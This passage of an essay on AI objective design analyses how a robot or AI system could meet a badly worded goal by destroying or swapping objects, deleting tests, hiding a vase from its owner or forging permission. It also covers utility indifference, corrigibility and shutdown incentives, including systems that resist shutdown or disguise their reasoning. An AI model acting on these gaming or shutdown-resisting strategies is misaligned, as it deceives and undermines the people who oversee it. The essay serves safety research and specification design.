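Suppose the designer has done all this. The evaluator finds the one vase in the room at the start, calls it $v$, and checks at the end that $v$ is not broken. With subscript 0 for the start and 1 for the end, the objective is

$$\exists x\,(V_0x \land \forall y\,(V_0y \rightarrow x = y) \land \neg B_1x)$$

If the robot breaks $v$, hides it in a cupboard and puts an unbroken vase on the shelf, it still fails, because $v$ is broken.

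But suppose the chute ends in a machine that grinds the vase to powder, so that $v$ no longer exists. If simple claims about a thing that doesn't exist are false, as in the negative free logics described in "What an objective returns when nothing fits its description", then "$v$ is broken" is false. So "$v$ is not broken" is true, and the robot passes. A program that reports breakage only when it finds pieces of the vase will also report none, because it will find neither the vase nor its pieces, though a person might well object that a vase ground to powder is as broken as a vase can be.

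The description is outside "not" in this objective. That was enough to block removal when the description applied at the end, because on Russell's analysis the objective then required a vase to exist at the end. Now that the description applies at the start, a vase only has to have been in the room before the robot did anything. The robot can no longer meet the objective by substituting another vase, but it can again meet it by removing the original.

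Philosophers disagree about whether a rigid term still refers to its object when that object is absent. *In Defence of Obstinacy* distinguishes *obstinate* rigidity, where it does, from *persistent* rigidity, where the term refers to nothing. Kripke wrote in both ways and deliberately avoided choosing. An evaluator can be built either way. One that keeps a record of $v$ follows the obstinate pattern, while the OMG standard is closer to the persistent one, since asking for a current property of a destroyed object gives `null`. Neither design guarantees that the evaluator will fail the robot, as the earlier examples of stored records and missing values showed.

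The objective therefore also needs the clause "and $v$ still exists", which is easy to get wrong. In the logic of Indrzejczak and Zawidzki, the collection of objects is the same at every moment, so the usual way to write that $v$ exists, $\exists x\,(x = v)$, remains true after the vase is gone. Artale and colleagues also allow the collection to grow over time, but not to shrink. In either system, existence at a moment has to be a separate property that a thing can lose. The same applies to a database that never deletes its records, because an entry for the vase doesn't show that the vase still exists.

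Requiring only that the vase still exist may also be too weak. If the chute ends in a heap of soft cardboard, the vase may land outside the building unbroken, and the robot will have met the objective. The owner presumably wanted the vase in the room, or on the shelf, and the designer should write that into the objective. A location requirement also covers existence, since the vase has to exist to be in the required place.

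The table below compares the readings on five outcomes. In "destroyed", the original vase has gone through the grinder and the room has no vase. In "swapped", the original has gone through the grinder, but an unbroken substitute is in the room. In "duplicated", the original is unbroken and a second unbroken vase is beside it.

| Reading of "the vase is not broken" | Intact | Broken | Destroyed | Swapped | Duplicated |
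|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end, exactly one vase is in the room, and it is not broken | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| It is not the case that, at the end, exactly one vase is in the room and it is broken | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| The one vase in the room at the start is not broken at the end | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| The one vase in the room at the start is still in the room at the end, and is not broken | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass |
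| The one vase in the room at the start is the only vase in the room at the end, and is not broken | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |

All five readings agree about the intact and the broken vase, so a designer who tested only those outcomes couldn't tell the readings apart. If the objective is only that the original vase is not broken at the end, the robot passes in the "swapped" column because the original no longer exists, and it would pass even if the substitute were in pieces.

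### Rewriting an objective

A designer can turn an ordinary sentence into a safer objective in five steps.

1. Mark every description, including possessives and pronouns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a view on which a pronoun can stand for a whole description, so that in "A man came in the room. He turned on the TV", "he" means "the man who came in the room". In "put the vase on the shelf and make sure it isn't broken", "it" might mean "the vase you put on the shelf". If the robot never puts a vase on the shelf, that description is empty.
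2. Mark every operator, such as "not", "always" or "at the end", and decide whether each description belongs inside or outside it. ("If" needs separate treatment, in "Objectives with a condition the system can make false".)
3. Write a moment next to every description and every property. They need not be the same moment.
4. State existence, uniqueness and identity over time as separate clauses, or decide to leave one out.
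5. Work out the result for each of the five outcomes, and for mixtures of them, such as a broken original with a substitute next to it.

For the vase, this produces: "Exactly one vase is in the room at the start. Call it $v$. At the end, $v$ is in the room and $v$ is not broken." For the failing test, it produces: "Exactly one test fails at the start. Call it $t$. At the end, $t$ is still in the test suite with its text unchanged, and it passes." Without the words "with its text unchanged", a program could meet the objective by keeping the test's name and replacing its contents with something that always passes.

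The same steps work for groups. The clinic raised its mean health score from 6 to 8.33 by transferring its two sickest patients. If the objective is the mean score of the original five patients, wherever they are now, the transfer leaves the mean at 6. To calculate it, the clinic has to keep in touch with former patients and decide what score to give a patient who has died.

### What the extra clauses cost

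Under the existence clause, the robot can fail because of something it didn't do. If the owner gives the vase to a friend halfway through the task, the robot fails. Worse, a capable robot would have a reason to stop the owner from giving it away. The designer can make an exception for removal by the owner, but then the evaluator has to check whether the vase is there and, if it isn't, who removed it.

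The evaluator can easily ensure that there is exactly one vase at the start. It can count the vases before the robot moves, when nothing the robot does can affect the count, and refuse to start if there are none or several.

Requiring exactly one vase in the room at the end is meant to stop the robot from adding vases, but it can also give the robot a reason to remove one. If a visitor arrives with flowers in a vase, the room contains two vases, and the robot fails unless it sends the visitor's down the chute. The OMG standard's `oclIsNew` operation detects objects created during the task, but a vase from the hallway wouldn't count as new because it already existed. Once the objective specifies the original vase, an extra one can no longer hide the original's condition, so the designer can usually drop the uniqueness clause unless the owner minds having two vases.

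The clause about identity over time takes the most work to check. Even in software, the evaluator has to remember how things were at the start. According to *On the Implementation of @pre* (2009), the `@pre` marker is simple in concept but hard for programmers to implement, and OMG makes support for it optional because it depends on the technical platform. One difficulty is knowing what to store. Suppose an objective mentions the starting position of whichever vase is on the shelf at the end. When the robot starts, the evaluator can't know which vase that will be, so it has to record the position of every vase the robot could reach.

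Fixing the object makes it easier for a designer to prove something about an objective in advance. Artale and colleagues studied how hard it is to work out whether a set of statements can be true together. In several of their logics, a program can always find the answer if every term keeps its referent, but no program can do so in every case if terms can change what they refer to. They attribute the difficulty to changing terms making it possible to count without limit across different moments. In some logics of knowledge, though, allowing terms to change makes the problem no harder. Scoring one finished run is also much easier than proving something about all possible runs.

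A variable in the evaluator's memory can't guarantee that the physical vase on the shelf is the original. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that anyone who uses a term rigidly over time is committed to the same thing existing at different times. Some philosophers hold instead that what we call one object is a series of momentary things, linked by similarity or by cause and effect. Critics reply that people who hope to be alive tomorrow would not be comforted to hear that somebody very similar will be.

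Camera tracking often relies on similarity. The software matches the vase in one frame to whatever looks most like it in the next, so if something blocks the view for a few seconds, it can mistake a good replica for the original. The designer could attach a tag to the vase, but "the vase with the tag" is still a description, and a robot that can move a vase can probably move the tag to a different one. It would be harder to fake a match with close-up photographs of the original's glaze. The designer would still have to decide whether a vase that the robot has broken and glued back together, perhaps with a new handle, counts as the same vase.

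## Whether removal is what the person wanted

With all the clauses from the last section in place, the robot fails if it gets rid of the vase. That is the right result for a vase, but people often describe things they would be glad to lose. Before deciding how the objective should treat removal, a designer needs to know whether the requester would want it, and the wording of the request seldom makes this clear. Philosophers of language have argued about such wordings for decades, often using a sentence about a ghost as an example.

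### The ghost in the attic

*Descriptions and non-doxastic attitude ascriptions* (Rostworowski, 2017) gives a story in which the sentence "Hans wants the ghost in his attic to be quiet tonight" seems true. Hans lives in an old house, believes that a ghost haunts his attic and is afraid of ghosts. He has to finish his thesis tonight, so he wants quiet. He doesn't want there to be a ghost, and there isn't one.

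Russell's analysis gives the sentence two readings, depending on whether the description falls inside or outside the scope of "wants". Let $Gx$ mean that $x$ is a ghost in Hans's attic, $Qx$ that $x$ is quiet tonight, and $W$ "Hans wants it to be the case that". With the description inside, the sentence becomes

$$W\,\exists x\,(Gx \land \forall y\,(Gy \rightarrow x = y) \land Qx)$$

On this reading, Hans wants his attic to contain exactly one ghost, and a quiet one, although he would much rather have none. With the description outside, it becomes

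$$\exists x\,(Gx \land \forall y\,(Gy \rightarrow x = y) \land W\,Qx)$$

On the second reading, there really is a ghost in the attic and Hans wants it to be quiet, so the report can be true only if ghosts exist. On the first reading, Hans wants there to be a ghost in the attic and wants it to be quiet. That would also make a strange objective, because a machine that found the attic empty could meet it only by bringing in a quiet ghost.

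Schoubye explains that Russell's analysis works better for beliefs than for wishes. It turns "Bertrand believes that the king of France is bald" into "Bertrand believes that there is exactly one king of France and that he is bald". The report stays true, since Bertrand does believe that there is a king. But people can believe that something exists without wanting it to exist, so the same addition can make a true report of a wish false.

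### Taking the ghost for granted

Irene Heim and Paul Elbourne, two of the critics who raised this problem for Russell, start from the theory that "the ghost" presupposes a ghost instead of asserting that there is one. They combine it with an observation by the linguist Lauri Karttunen. Someone who says "Sue stopped smoking" takes for granted that Sue used to smoke. Someone who says "Bertrand hopes that Sue stopped smoking" takes for granted only that Bertrand *believes* she used to, and can add "but she never smoked" without contradiction. By the same rule, the sentence about Hans presupposes that he believes there is a ghost, and what he wants concerns only its noise.

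Part of their evidence is an example in which someone says, "I'm not sure there are any ghosts in my attic." If the speaker adds, "I want my attic to have exactly one ghost in it tonight, and a quiet one", the wish is odd but consistent. If the speaker instead adds, "I want the ghost in my attic to be quiet tonight", this seems to contradict the first statement. On Russell's analysis, the two wishes should mean the same thing.

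The problem also arises outside wishes. Elbourne (2017), in *Definite descriptions and negative existential quantifiers*, uses the sentence "No boy sold the dog he had bought". On Russell's analysis it means that no boy bought exactly one dog and sold it, which is true if no boy bought a dog, or if every boy bought two and sold both. Elbourne holds that the English sentence is not true in either case. A programmer who used Russell's version to check that the boys had kept their dogs would pass boys who never had any.

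Schoubye agrees that Russell's analysis fails here, but argues that the rival account fails too. On that account, "the ghost" refers to whatever Hans believes is up there, much as a name would. In Schoubye's counterexample, three murderers are on trial and Bertrand has bet that the court will convict at least one. "Bertrand wants a murderer to be convicted tonight" is true, although he would prefer that nobody had committed murder. The phrase "a murderer" can't refer to one of the three, because Bertrand doesn't mind which one the court convicts. It can't refer to all three either, because then he would want three convictions.

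The compromise view that a description both presupposes and asserts existence doesn't help. Even when everyone knows there is a murderer, "Hans wants the murderer to be convicted" reports a different wish from "Hans wants there to be a murderer and for him to be convicted". Schoubye proposes a new account of "a" and "the", but says a full solution for verbs such as "wants" needs further theory.

### Smith's murderer

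According to Borisov (2017), in *Definite Descriptions in Desire Reports*, Murali Ramachandran used another example against Russell, "Jones wants Smith's murderer caught". If the description is read as part of what Jones wants, then Jones wants exactly one person to have murdered Smith and the police to have caught that person, which seems to imply that Jones wants Smith dead.

David Kaplan and Stephen Neale reply that people don't want everything that follows from what they want. Kaplan compares this to Diogenes, who wondered whether there were honest men but not whether there were men. Elbourne answers that the objection doesn't depend on assuming that people want everything that follows from what they want. The reports "Hans wants the ghost to be quiet" and "Hans wants there to be exactly one ghost and for it to be quiet" differ, whatever else follows from them.

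Rostworowski therefore defends Russell differently, by denying that we can always swap equivalent clauses after "wants". Suppose Jones is playing a chess master and has no chance of winning. He refuses help because he wants to lose honourably. It would be wrong to report that he wants to lose and to do it honourably, although anyone who loses honourably has done both.

Suppose that $p$ guarantees $q$, and that someone wants $p$ but not $q$. Then "$q$ and $p$" is equivalent to $p$. If we could swap equivalents, this person would want "$q$ and $p$", and so would want $q$, which contradicts the assumption. The argument relies on the rule that anyone who wants two things together wants each of them, and this rule has apparent exceptions. If Nicolas wants to fly on Concorde and pay nothing, but would never spend his savings on a ticket, it can seem false that he wants to fly on Concorde. Rostworowski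 replies that the flight still attracts Nicolas, even if he doesn't want it all things considered.

The chess example matters in practice because designers often split a task into parts and give credit for each. A player who gets one point for losing and another for behaving honourably has a reason to lose a game he could win. Likewise, if a designer splits Hans's wish into "there is a ghost" and "it is quiet", a machine earns credit for there being a ghost.

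Rinner (2024), in *Attitude ascriptions*, argues that this defence of Russell fails because the same problem arises for doubt. Someone who doubts that there is a ghost in the attic should also doubt that there is exactly one ghost in the attic and that it will be quiet tonight. On Russell's analysis, that amounts to doubting that the ghost in the attic will be quiet tonight. Yet someone who claimed to doubt both that there was a ghost and that the ghost would be quiet would sound confused. Rostworowski's explanation doesn't apply here, because doubting that two things are both true doesn't mean doubting each of them. For example, Jones can know that he lost and still doubt that he lost and did so honourably.

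Borisov keeps Russell's analysis and adds a second operator. Let $B$ mean "Jones believes that", $Ax$ that $x$ is under arrest, and $M!x$ that $x$, and nobody else, murdered Smith. The report about Jones then has three parts:

$$W\,\exists x\,(M!x \land Ax) \;\land\; B\,\exists x\,M!x \;\land\; \neg B\,\exists x\,(M!x \land Ax)$$

In every outcome that Jones wants, exactly one person murdered Smith and is under arrest. Jones already believes that exactly one person murdered Smith, but he doesn't yet believe that the murderer is under arrest. Taking away that belief leaves the arrest, which Borisov calls the *object* of the desire. He calls the belief that someone murdered Smith its *presupposition*. Borisov admits that in general a formula of this kind can't show which belief underlies which desire.

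The analysis fits Jones better than Hans. Nobody can undo Smith's murder, so every outcome still open to Jones includes it. But a ghost could leave, and if Hans would be happy with an empty attic, not every outcome he wants contains a ghost. Even so, Borisov and Russell's critics draw a similar distinction between what the person believes is there and what the person wants to change. A designer can draw it too without deciding who is right about the meaning of "the".

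### What would still be missing?

"The owner wants the vase in the room to be unbroken" has the same grammar as the sentences about Hans and Jones, but the three people want different things if what they describe disappears.

The owner wants the vase to exist *and* to be unbroken, so removing it is a failure. Hans would be at least as happy with no ghost as with a quiet one. Jones regrets that there is a murderer at all, but he would not get what he asked for if the murderer vanished without trace. No rule about the word "the" could give the right result in all three cases, because the right result depends on the people and their reasons. When a request presupposes that the thing exists, the person making it may never have considered what should happen if it doesn't.

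A designer can find out whether removal is what the person wanted by asking, "If the thing were gone tomorrow, what would you still be missing?" The vase's owner would be missing the vase, and Hans would be missing nothing. Jones would be missing an arrest, because the police can't arrest a murderer who has vanished.

Removal is a failure for both the owner and Jones, but their requests differ when nothing fits the description at the start. An owner with no vase might be pleased if the robot found one, but nobody wants a murder so that the police can solve it. If a police force earns credit for each murderer it catches and loses nothing for each murder, it earns more credit in a year with more murders. So an objective for Jones's request should penalise losing a murderer without rewarding the existence of one.

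"Fix the failing test" is usually like Jones's request. If someone deletes the test, the programmer still lacks a working program and now has no warning that it is broken. But if the test checks a feature that the company dropped last year, deleting it loses nothing and is the right repair. The person asking may not know which case applies until somebody looks, so the objective should let a machine report that the test is obsolete instead of requiring it to make the test pass.

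Suppose the objective is "clear the complaints" and a shop has 40 open complaints, 15 of which are duplicates. Deleting the duplicates harms nobody, because the originals remain. Deleting the other 25 leaves customers without their refunds or repairs. The manager might want those deleted even though the customers wouldn't, especially if head office judges managers by the number of open complaints, so a designer has to decide whose wishes count.

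How the thing is removed also matters. Hans would be content if the ghost moved out, but not if somebody silenced it by burning down the house. The designer should ask whether the person would want each method of removal that a machine might find, not whether they would want removal in general. The section "What evolved programs and trained models have done" covers whether a trained model can work out the answers from the wording of a request.

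### A painless end to everyone

The question is hardest to answer when people are removed, because they may be the only ones who could say what was missing. Moral philosophers have discussed an extreme case since the 1950s.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper suggested that public policy should aim at the least avoidable suffering, not the greatest happiness. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart named this idea *negative utilitarianism* and raised a lasting objection to it. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Using it would prevent all future human suffering, since everyone now alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally. A duty to minimise suffering would therefore require the ruler to use the weapon, which Smart thought plainly wicked.

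One reply is that Popper offered the rule as only one part of morality. He listed it beside two others, on tolerance and on resisting tyranny, and a ruler who exterminates the population does not respect those. But this reply relies on the other rules to forbid using the weapon, so Smart's objection still stands against anyone who thinks that minimising suffering is our *only* duty.

Some negative utilitarians point out that a real attempt to kill everyone would probably fail, leaving terrified and injured survivors. That is a good practical reason not to try, but the ruler in Smart's example has a weapon that works, so the risk of failure doesn't settle what the theory requires in that case.

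Others weaken the theory by giving happiness some weight. Suppose the future holds 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, and an empty world is worth 0. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the future is worth 100 − 3 × 20 = 40, so the ruler should leave the weapon alone. If suffering counts six times as much, the future is worth −20, which is less than an empty world, and the objection applies again. Defenders of this version have to say how much more suffering counts than happiness, and accept that a sufficiently miserable future would be worse than none.

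Simon Knutsson argues in *The World Destruction Argument* (2019) that Smart's objection also applies to traditional utilitarianism, which aims to maximize happiness minus suffering. Suppose that ten people can each expect 5 units of net happiness, and that someone could kill them painlessly and replace them with ten others who would each have 6. The total would rise from 50 to 60, so traditional utilitarianism requires the killing. It would also require killing everyone without replacing them if the future held more suffering than happiness. Knutsson concludes that Smart's argument gives no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism.

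I don't see an easy way out for the traditional utilitarian here, because replying that replacement is impractical is the same kind of reply that Smart's example ruled out.

  

But the comparison doesn't make negative utilitarianism true. Someone who thinks it's wrong to kill people to get a better total can reject both theories.

Replacing the population is like swapping the vase. The total counts the happiness of whoever exists at the end, so new people can make up for the loss of the old ones. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson defended a view that avoids this. He argued that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". On his view, the replacements' happiness is no reason to create them, so it can't justify killing anyone. Critics object that this neutrality makes it hard to explain why it would be bad if people stopped having children.

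### Leaving no preference frustrated

Some utilitarians care about whether people get what they want rather than how they feel. If the aim is for nobody to have a frustrated preference, killing everyone seems to achieve it, because nobody would be left to have preferences.

As with the vase, the result depends on when the description applies. "No preference that anyone holds at the end is frustrated" is true of an empty world. "No preference that anyone holds now is frustrated in the end" is false if the ruler uses the weapon, because most people now alive want to go on living. The second version assumes that an event can frustrate a preference even though the person who held it no longer exists. Followers of the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who held that death is nothing to us, would dispute that assumption.

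Counting present preferences may not be enough to rule out the weapon, either. Killing everyone frustrates the wishes of one generation, but it also prevents all the frustrations of later ones. If later frustrations count equally, preventing them could outweigh the wish of everyone now alive to survive. To avoid this conclusion, a defender has to give present people a special claim, or hold that killing is wrong even when it reduces total frustration.

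The philosopher Christoph Fehige argued in 1998 that we do no good by creating a preference and then satisfying it. In his example, we paint a tree near the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Kate now has one more satisfied preference, but she seems to have gained nothing. Fehige concludes that having a satisfied preference is no better than having no preference. On his view, an empty world is as good as one in which everybody gets everything they want, and better than one with a single frustrated preference.

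Peter Singer, a preference utilitarian for much of his career, found it hard to accept that a new preference counts as a negative until it is satisfied and as zero afterwards. That view implies it would be wrong to have a child who would be very happy but would not get a few of the things she wanted.

### What an empty world lacks

Traditional utilitarians think an empty world is better than a miserable one but worse than a happy one. Strict negative utilitarians think no world can be better than an empty one, because it contains no suffering and happiness adds no value. David Benatar reaches a similar conclusion in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) by arguing that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. A world without people has nobody to deprive, so its lack of pleasure is not bad.

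Benatar's opponents reject that asymmetry. Some say that if absent pain can be good without being good *for* anyone, absent pleasure can be bad in the same way. Others think a world can be worse than another because it contains no love, knowledge or joy, even if nobody in it is worse off.

Someone can prefer an empty world without wanting to kill people to bring it about. Benatar distinguishes lives worth starting from lives worth continuing, and he wants humanity to die out by no longer having children. People who already exist have an interest in staying alive that merely possible people don't have.

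## Choosing what absence is worth

A designer who knows what the person would miss still has to choose an *absence value*, the score for an outcome in which nothing fits the objective's description. If Hans would be happy with an empty attic, it can score as much as a quiet ghost. The vase is harder to score, because the robot gains by throwing it away if a missing vase scores too much, and by stopping the owner from taking away her own property if it scores too little.

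### Removing the vase before or after it breaks

Let an intact vase score 1, a broken one 0 and a missing one $e$. As before, carrying the vase breaks it with probability 0.1 and using the chute costs 0.05, even if only for the pieces. The robot can follow one of three plans, with these expected scores (averages over many runs):

- carry the vase, and leave the pieces if it breaks: $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$;
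- send the vase down the chute at once: $e - 0.05$;
- carry the vase, and send the pieces down the chute only if it breaks: $0.9 + 0.1(e - 0.05)$.

Removing the vase at once beats honest carrying only if $e$ is above 0.95. Removing just the pieces is *selective removal*, because the robot removes the object only when it would otherwise count against the score. Selective removal beats honest carrying whenever $e$ is above 0.05.

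| Absence value $e$ | Carry, leave any pieces | Remove at once | Carry, remove any pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | −0.05 | 0.895 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.945 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.985 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.995 |

An absence value of 0.9, the same as an honest robot's average score, stops the robot from throwing the vase away at the start, which would score 0.85. But it rewards the robot for removing the pieces once the vase has broken, since removing them scores 0.85 and leaving them scores 0. A robot that removes them raises its average to 0.985.

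The bottom row corresponds to "There is no broken vase in the room". Selective removal is the best plan for that row too. Someone who inspected the room after each run would find an intact vase nine times out of ten and never a broken one. They would have to count the missing vases to notice anything wrong.

If the chance of breakage is $p$ and removal carries a penalty of $c$, selective removal gains $p(e - c)$ over honest carrying. A more careful robot gains less from it, but the threshold stays at $e = c$ because the robot decides whether to remove the vase after it has broken.

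### Guarding the vase against its owner

These figures suggest giving a missing vase a score $e$ of 0, or 0.05 at most. A score this low also gives the robot a reason to stop the owner from taking the vase away. If the robot has put the vase safely on the shelf and the owner comes to take it to a friend's house, the robot's score will fall from 1 to $e$, so it gains by stopping her if doing so loses it less than $1 - e$. With $e = 0.05$, it would give up as much as 0.95 of a point to hide the vase or lock the door.

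The robot can gain by hiding the vase without being sure that she will take it. If hiding the vase carries a penalty of 0.1 and lowers the chance of her taking it from 0.5 to 0.1, hiding gains $0.4(1 - e)$, which exceeds the penalty whenever $e$ is below 0.75.

No constant $e$ removes both the reason for selective removal and the reason for stopping the owner. The first requires $e$ to be at most 0.05, and the second requires $e$ to be at least 1 if it must hold however easily the robot could stop the owner.

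That conclusion assumes that the robot maximises its expected score and that, if the vase breaks, it can notice and still get the pieces to the chute. It also assumes that the owner might take an intact vase, that the robot can prevent this while losing less than 0.95 points, and that the evaluator sees only that the vase is gone, not what condition it was in or who took it. If the owner would never take the vase, an absence value of 0 works.

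Whether a constant $e$ works also depends on how much each action lowers the robot's score. If removal lowers it by $c$ and stopping the owner lowers it by $b$, then $e$ works when it is at least $1 - b$ and at most $c$, so a suitable $e$ exists whenever $b + c$ is 1 or more. Suppose the designer locks the chute so that opening it lowers the score by 0.6, and arranges the house so that stopping the owner lowers it by 0.5. Any $e$ from 0.5 to 0.6 then gives the robot no reason to open the chute or stop the owner.

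*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proved a similar result about an AI system with a shutdown button. The system earns its normal score if nobody presses the button and a fixed score for shutting down if somebody does. If the fixed score is too low, the system will sacrifice some score to prevent the press, and if it is too high, the system will sacrifice some to cause one. A system that couldn't reach its own button might do harm so that its programmers would press it. According to *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, these results follow from maximising expected utility and don't rely on anything special about shutdown, so they carry over to vases.

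In their simplest model, Soares and colleagues can balance the two motives with a constant equal to the best score available without a press. They point out that this is hard in general, because the programmers may not know the system's expected score when they build it, and that score changes as the system works. A system that starts out indifferent to shutdown would have a reason to resist it if it then won the lottery. The robot's expected score also changes, from 0.9 before the move to either 1 or 0 after it.

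### Paying what the robot expected

The absence value can change with the robot's expected score. For example, when the vase disappears, the objective could give the robot the score it could have expected just beforehand if the vase had stayed and the robot had carried on with its job.

| When the vase goes | Payment | Robot's score if it removes the vase | Expected score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
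| Before the move | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| After a safe move | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| After a break | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |

Removal now loses 0.05 at every stage. If the owner takes the vase, the robot receives exactly what it expected, so it gains nothing by stopping or persuading her.

Armstrong (2010) introduced *utility indifference* in a paper of that name, using the example of an AI wired to explosives that a person can detonate. If the AI counts being blown up as a loss, it has a reason to take control of the detonator. Armstrong's remedy is to adjust the AI's utility function, $u$, so that an explosion makes no difference to its expected utility.

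For an event such as the explosion, the method groups together possible worlds that have the same history up to that moment. Within each group, let $U(E_1)$ be the average utility of the worlds where the event happens and $U(E_0)$ the average where it doesn't. In every world $\omega$ where the event happens, the new utility is

$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0)$$

This raises or lowers the scores of the worlds with the event until their average matches the average of the worlds without it. For the vase, one group might contain every run in which the vase was intact on the shelf until five o'clock. The runs in that group without removal score 1 on average, so the runs with removal are adjusted to average 1 too.

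The groups have to share the whole history up to the event. Soares and colleagues examine a simpler formula that fails because it holds only the system's first action fixed. When the system shuts down, it receives the average normal score that follows that action in cases where nobody presses the button. They describe a system that earns 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average over unpressed cases is 10, and the system also receives 10 after a press.

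A robot could exploit the same formula with a vase. If it removes the vase only after a break, every vase still in the room is intact. The average score of the runs without removal is 1, so the robot receives 1 for each removal and expects

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (1 - 0.05) = 0.995$$

instead of 0.9. A programmer who set the payment from the logs, by averaging the runs in which the vase was still there, would make exactly this mistake.

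Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give a similar reward to a robot that changes jobs. It first gives out wristbands at the door of a concert to customers who are old enough to drink, then works at the bar. At the door, it loses a point for asking for someone's ID, and another if a human, who checks 1% of customers, finds that it made a mistake. At the bar, it gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses a point for serving anyone else.

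If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, it expects about 0.50 points per customer. If it gives them to everybody, it expects 0.99, because it can then sell more drinks. It gains by making more people fit the description "customer with a wristband". To correct this, the robot receives an adjustment when it changes jobs, equal to the future reward it could have expected from the door job minus what it expects from the bar job. It then gains nothing from giving out extra wristbands, and it still serves drinks properly afterwards.

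Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest replacing the event with a hypothetical one. The bar reward could depend on whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. The vase objective could depend on whether the vase would still be in the room if the robot had carried it and never used the chute. If it would be, the robot needs an unbroken vase in the room to pass, and if not, it passes automatically. This removes both motives if the owner had always meant to take the vase. But if she takes it because she has just seen the robot wobble, the hypothetical vase is still in the room, so the robot gains by stopping her.

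Assigning a value to absence also works for groups. If the clinic's average counted each transferred patient at the score expected just before the transfer, transferring the sickest patients would no longer raise it, and nobody would need to follow them afterwards. The estimate would have to allow for expected decline, or the clinic could gain by transferring patients just before they got worse.

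### What the payment doesn't fix

A robot that loses nothing when the vase disappears has no reason to protect it. Suppose a cleaner mistakes the vase for rubbish, and the robot could prevent the mistake by speaking up, which would lower its score by 0.01. With an absence value of 0, the robot would speak up. If the absence value makes up for the loss of the vase, the robot would lose 0.01 by speaking up and gain nothing.

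The designer could give the reward only when the owner removes the vase, and 0 when anyone else does. The robot would then stop the cleaner from removing the vase, let the owner take it, and lose reward if it used the chute. But the evaluator would have to find out who removed the vase, as it did for the exception to the existence clause in "Which object is meant, and at what moment". A robot that had lost an intact vase to the cleaner could gain a full point by forging the owner's permission.

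Soares and colleagues prove something similar about shutdown. Their indifferent system won't do its normal work even slightly worse to keep its shutdown behaviour functioning. If it writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site, it has no reason to make the machines stop when someone presses the shutdown button. *Human Control* (2023) likewise finds that indifferent agents don't prepare for a shutdown instruction and may build other agents that ignore one. The vase robot might pile boxes against the owner's door to save a second, without aiming to keep her out.

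The score for absence also has to be based on an accurate estimate of the robot's prospects. If the estimate is more than 0.05 too high, the robot gains by removing the vase. If it is too low, the robot has a reason to block the owner. Suppose the vase has slipped from the robot's grip and is about to hit the floor. An evaluator that checks only whether the vase is in one piece might still estimate the robot's prospects at 0.9. A quick robot could knock the falling vase into the chute and score 0.85 instead of 0.

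It isn't obvious who should make the estimate. Armstrong thought that the AI would be much better than people at grouping possible worlds, but called delegating the task to it potentially dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the method has to use an agent's picture of the world even when that picture is wrong. The robot acts on what it expects, so if it expects 0.95 and an independent estimator gives 0.9, it still has a reason to block the owner. A designer can therefore use the robot's own estimate and trust the robot to report it honestly, or use an independent one and accept that some of the robot's motive remains.

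Exact indifference causes a further problem when removal carries no penalty. In the table, the robot prefers to keep the vase only because of the 0.05 penalty. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that if a system is kept precisely indifferent, the action it selects will often be undefined. The designer could set the reward for absence slightly below what the robot expected, say 0.01 below. The robot would then always lose at least 0.01 by removing the vase, but it would also have a reason to give up to 0.01 of reward to stop the owner.

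*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) deals with the tie differently. In the main example, an agent crosses a grid towards a target and passes a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. A button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. If the designer penalises refusing a request, the agent makes a detour to push the button. If the designer rewards accepting one, the agent goes out of its way to trigger requests.

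Hudson's method first lets the agent refuse any request without penalty, so a detour to the button only wastes time. The reward for each action is then its predicted long-run value *as if the agent refused requests*, whether or not it does, plus a small bonus for accepting. The agent considers only this immediate reward, which it receives after choosing the action but before carrying it out. Going straight to the target and accepting requests therefore scores best.

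Hudson proves that, for a broad class of goals and under stated conditions, this makes an agent accept changes without performing worse at its original goal. The method worked in small gridworlds. In a test with language models, it reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught and shut down, but that test changed only the prompt, so it is weak evidence about training a model on such rewards. Hudson also notes that the method doesn't strictly discourage the agent from preventing requests when doing so has no downside for the agent.

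Rewards of this kind have limits. Soares and colleagues want a system to shut down when told to, neither prevent nor cause the instruction, pass this behaviour on to any agents it builds, and otherwise do its job. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can secure all of this across a class of problems in which the agent can, among other things, permanently replace its own rewards. The vase robot can't replace its rewards, so this approach can still work for it, but a designer shouldn't assume that the same reward would control a system that can.

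### Drawing what affects what

A designer can look for an agent's possible motives before choosing any numbers by drawing a *causal influence diagram*. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the diagram's three kinds of variables: the agent's decisions, its utility (its score), and the rest of the world. Arrows show which variables affect which, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

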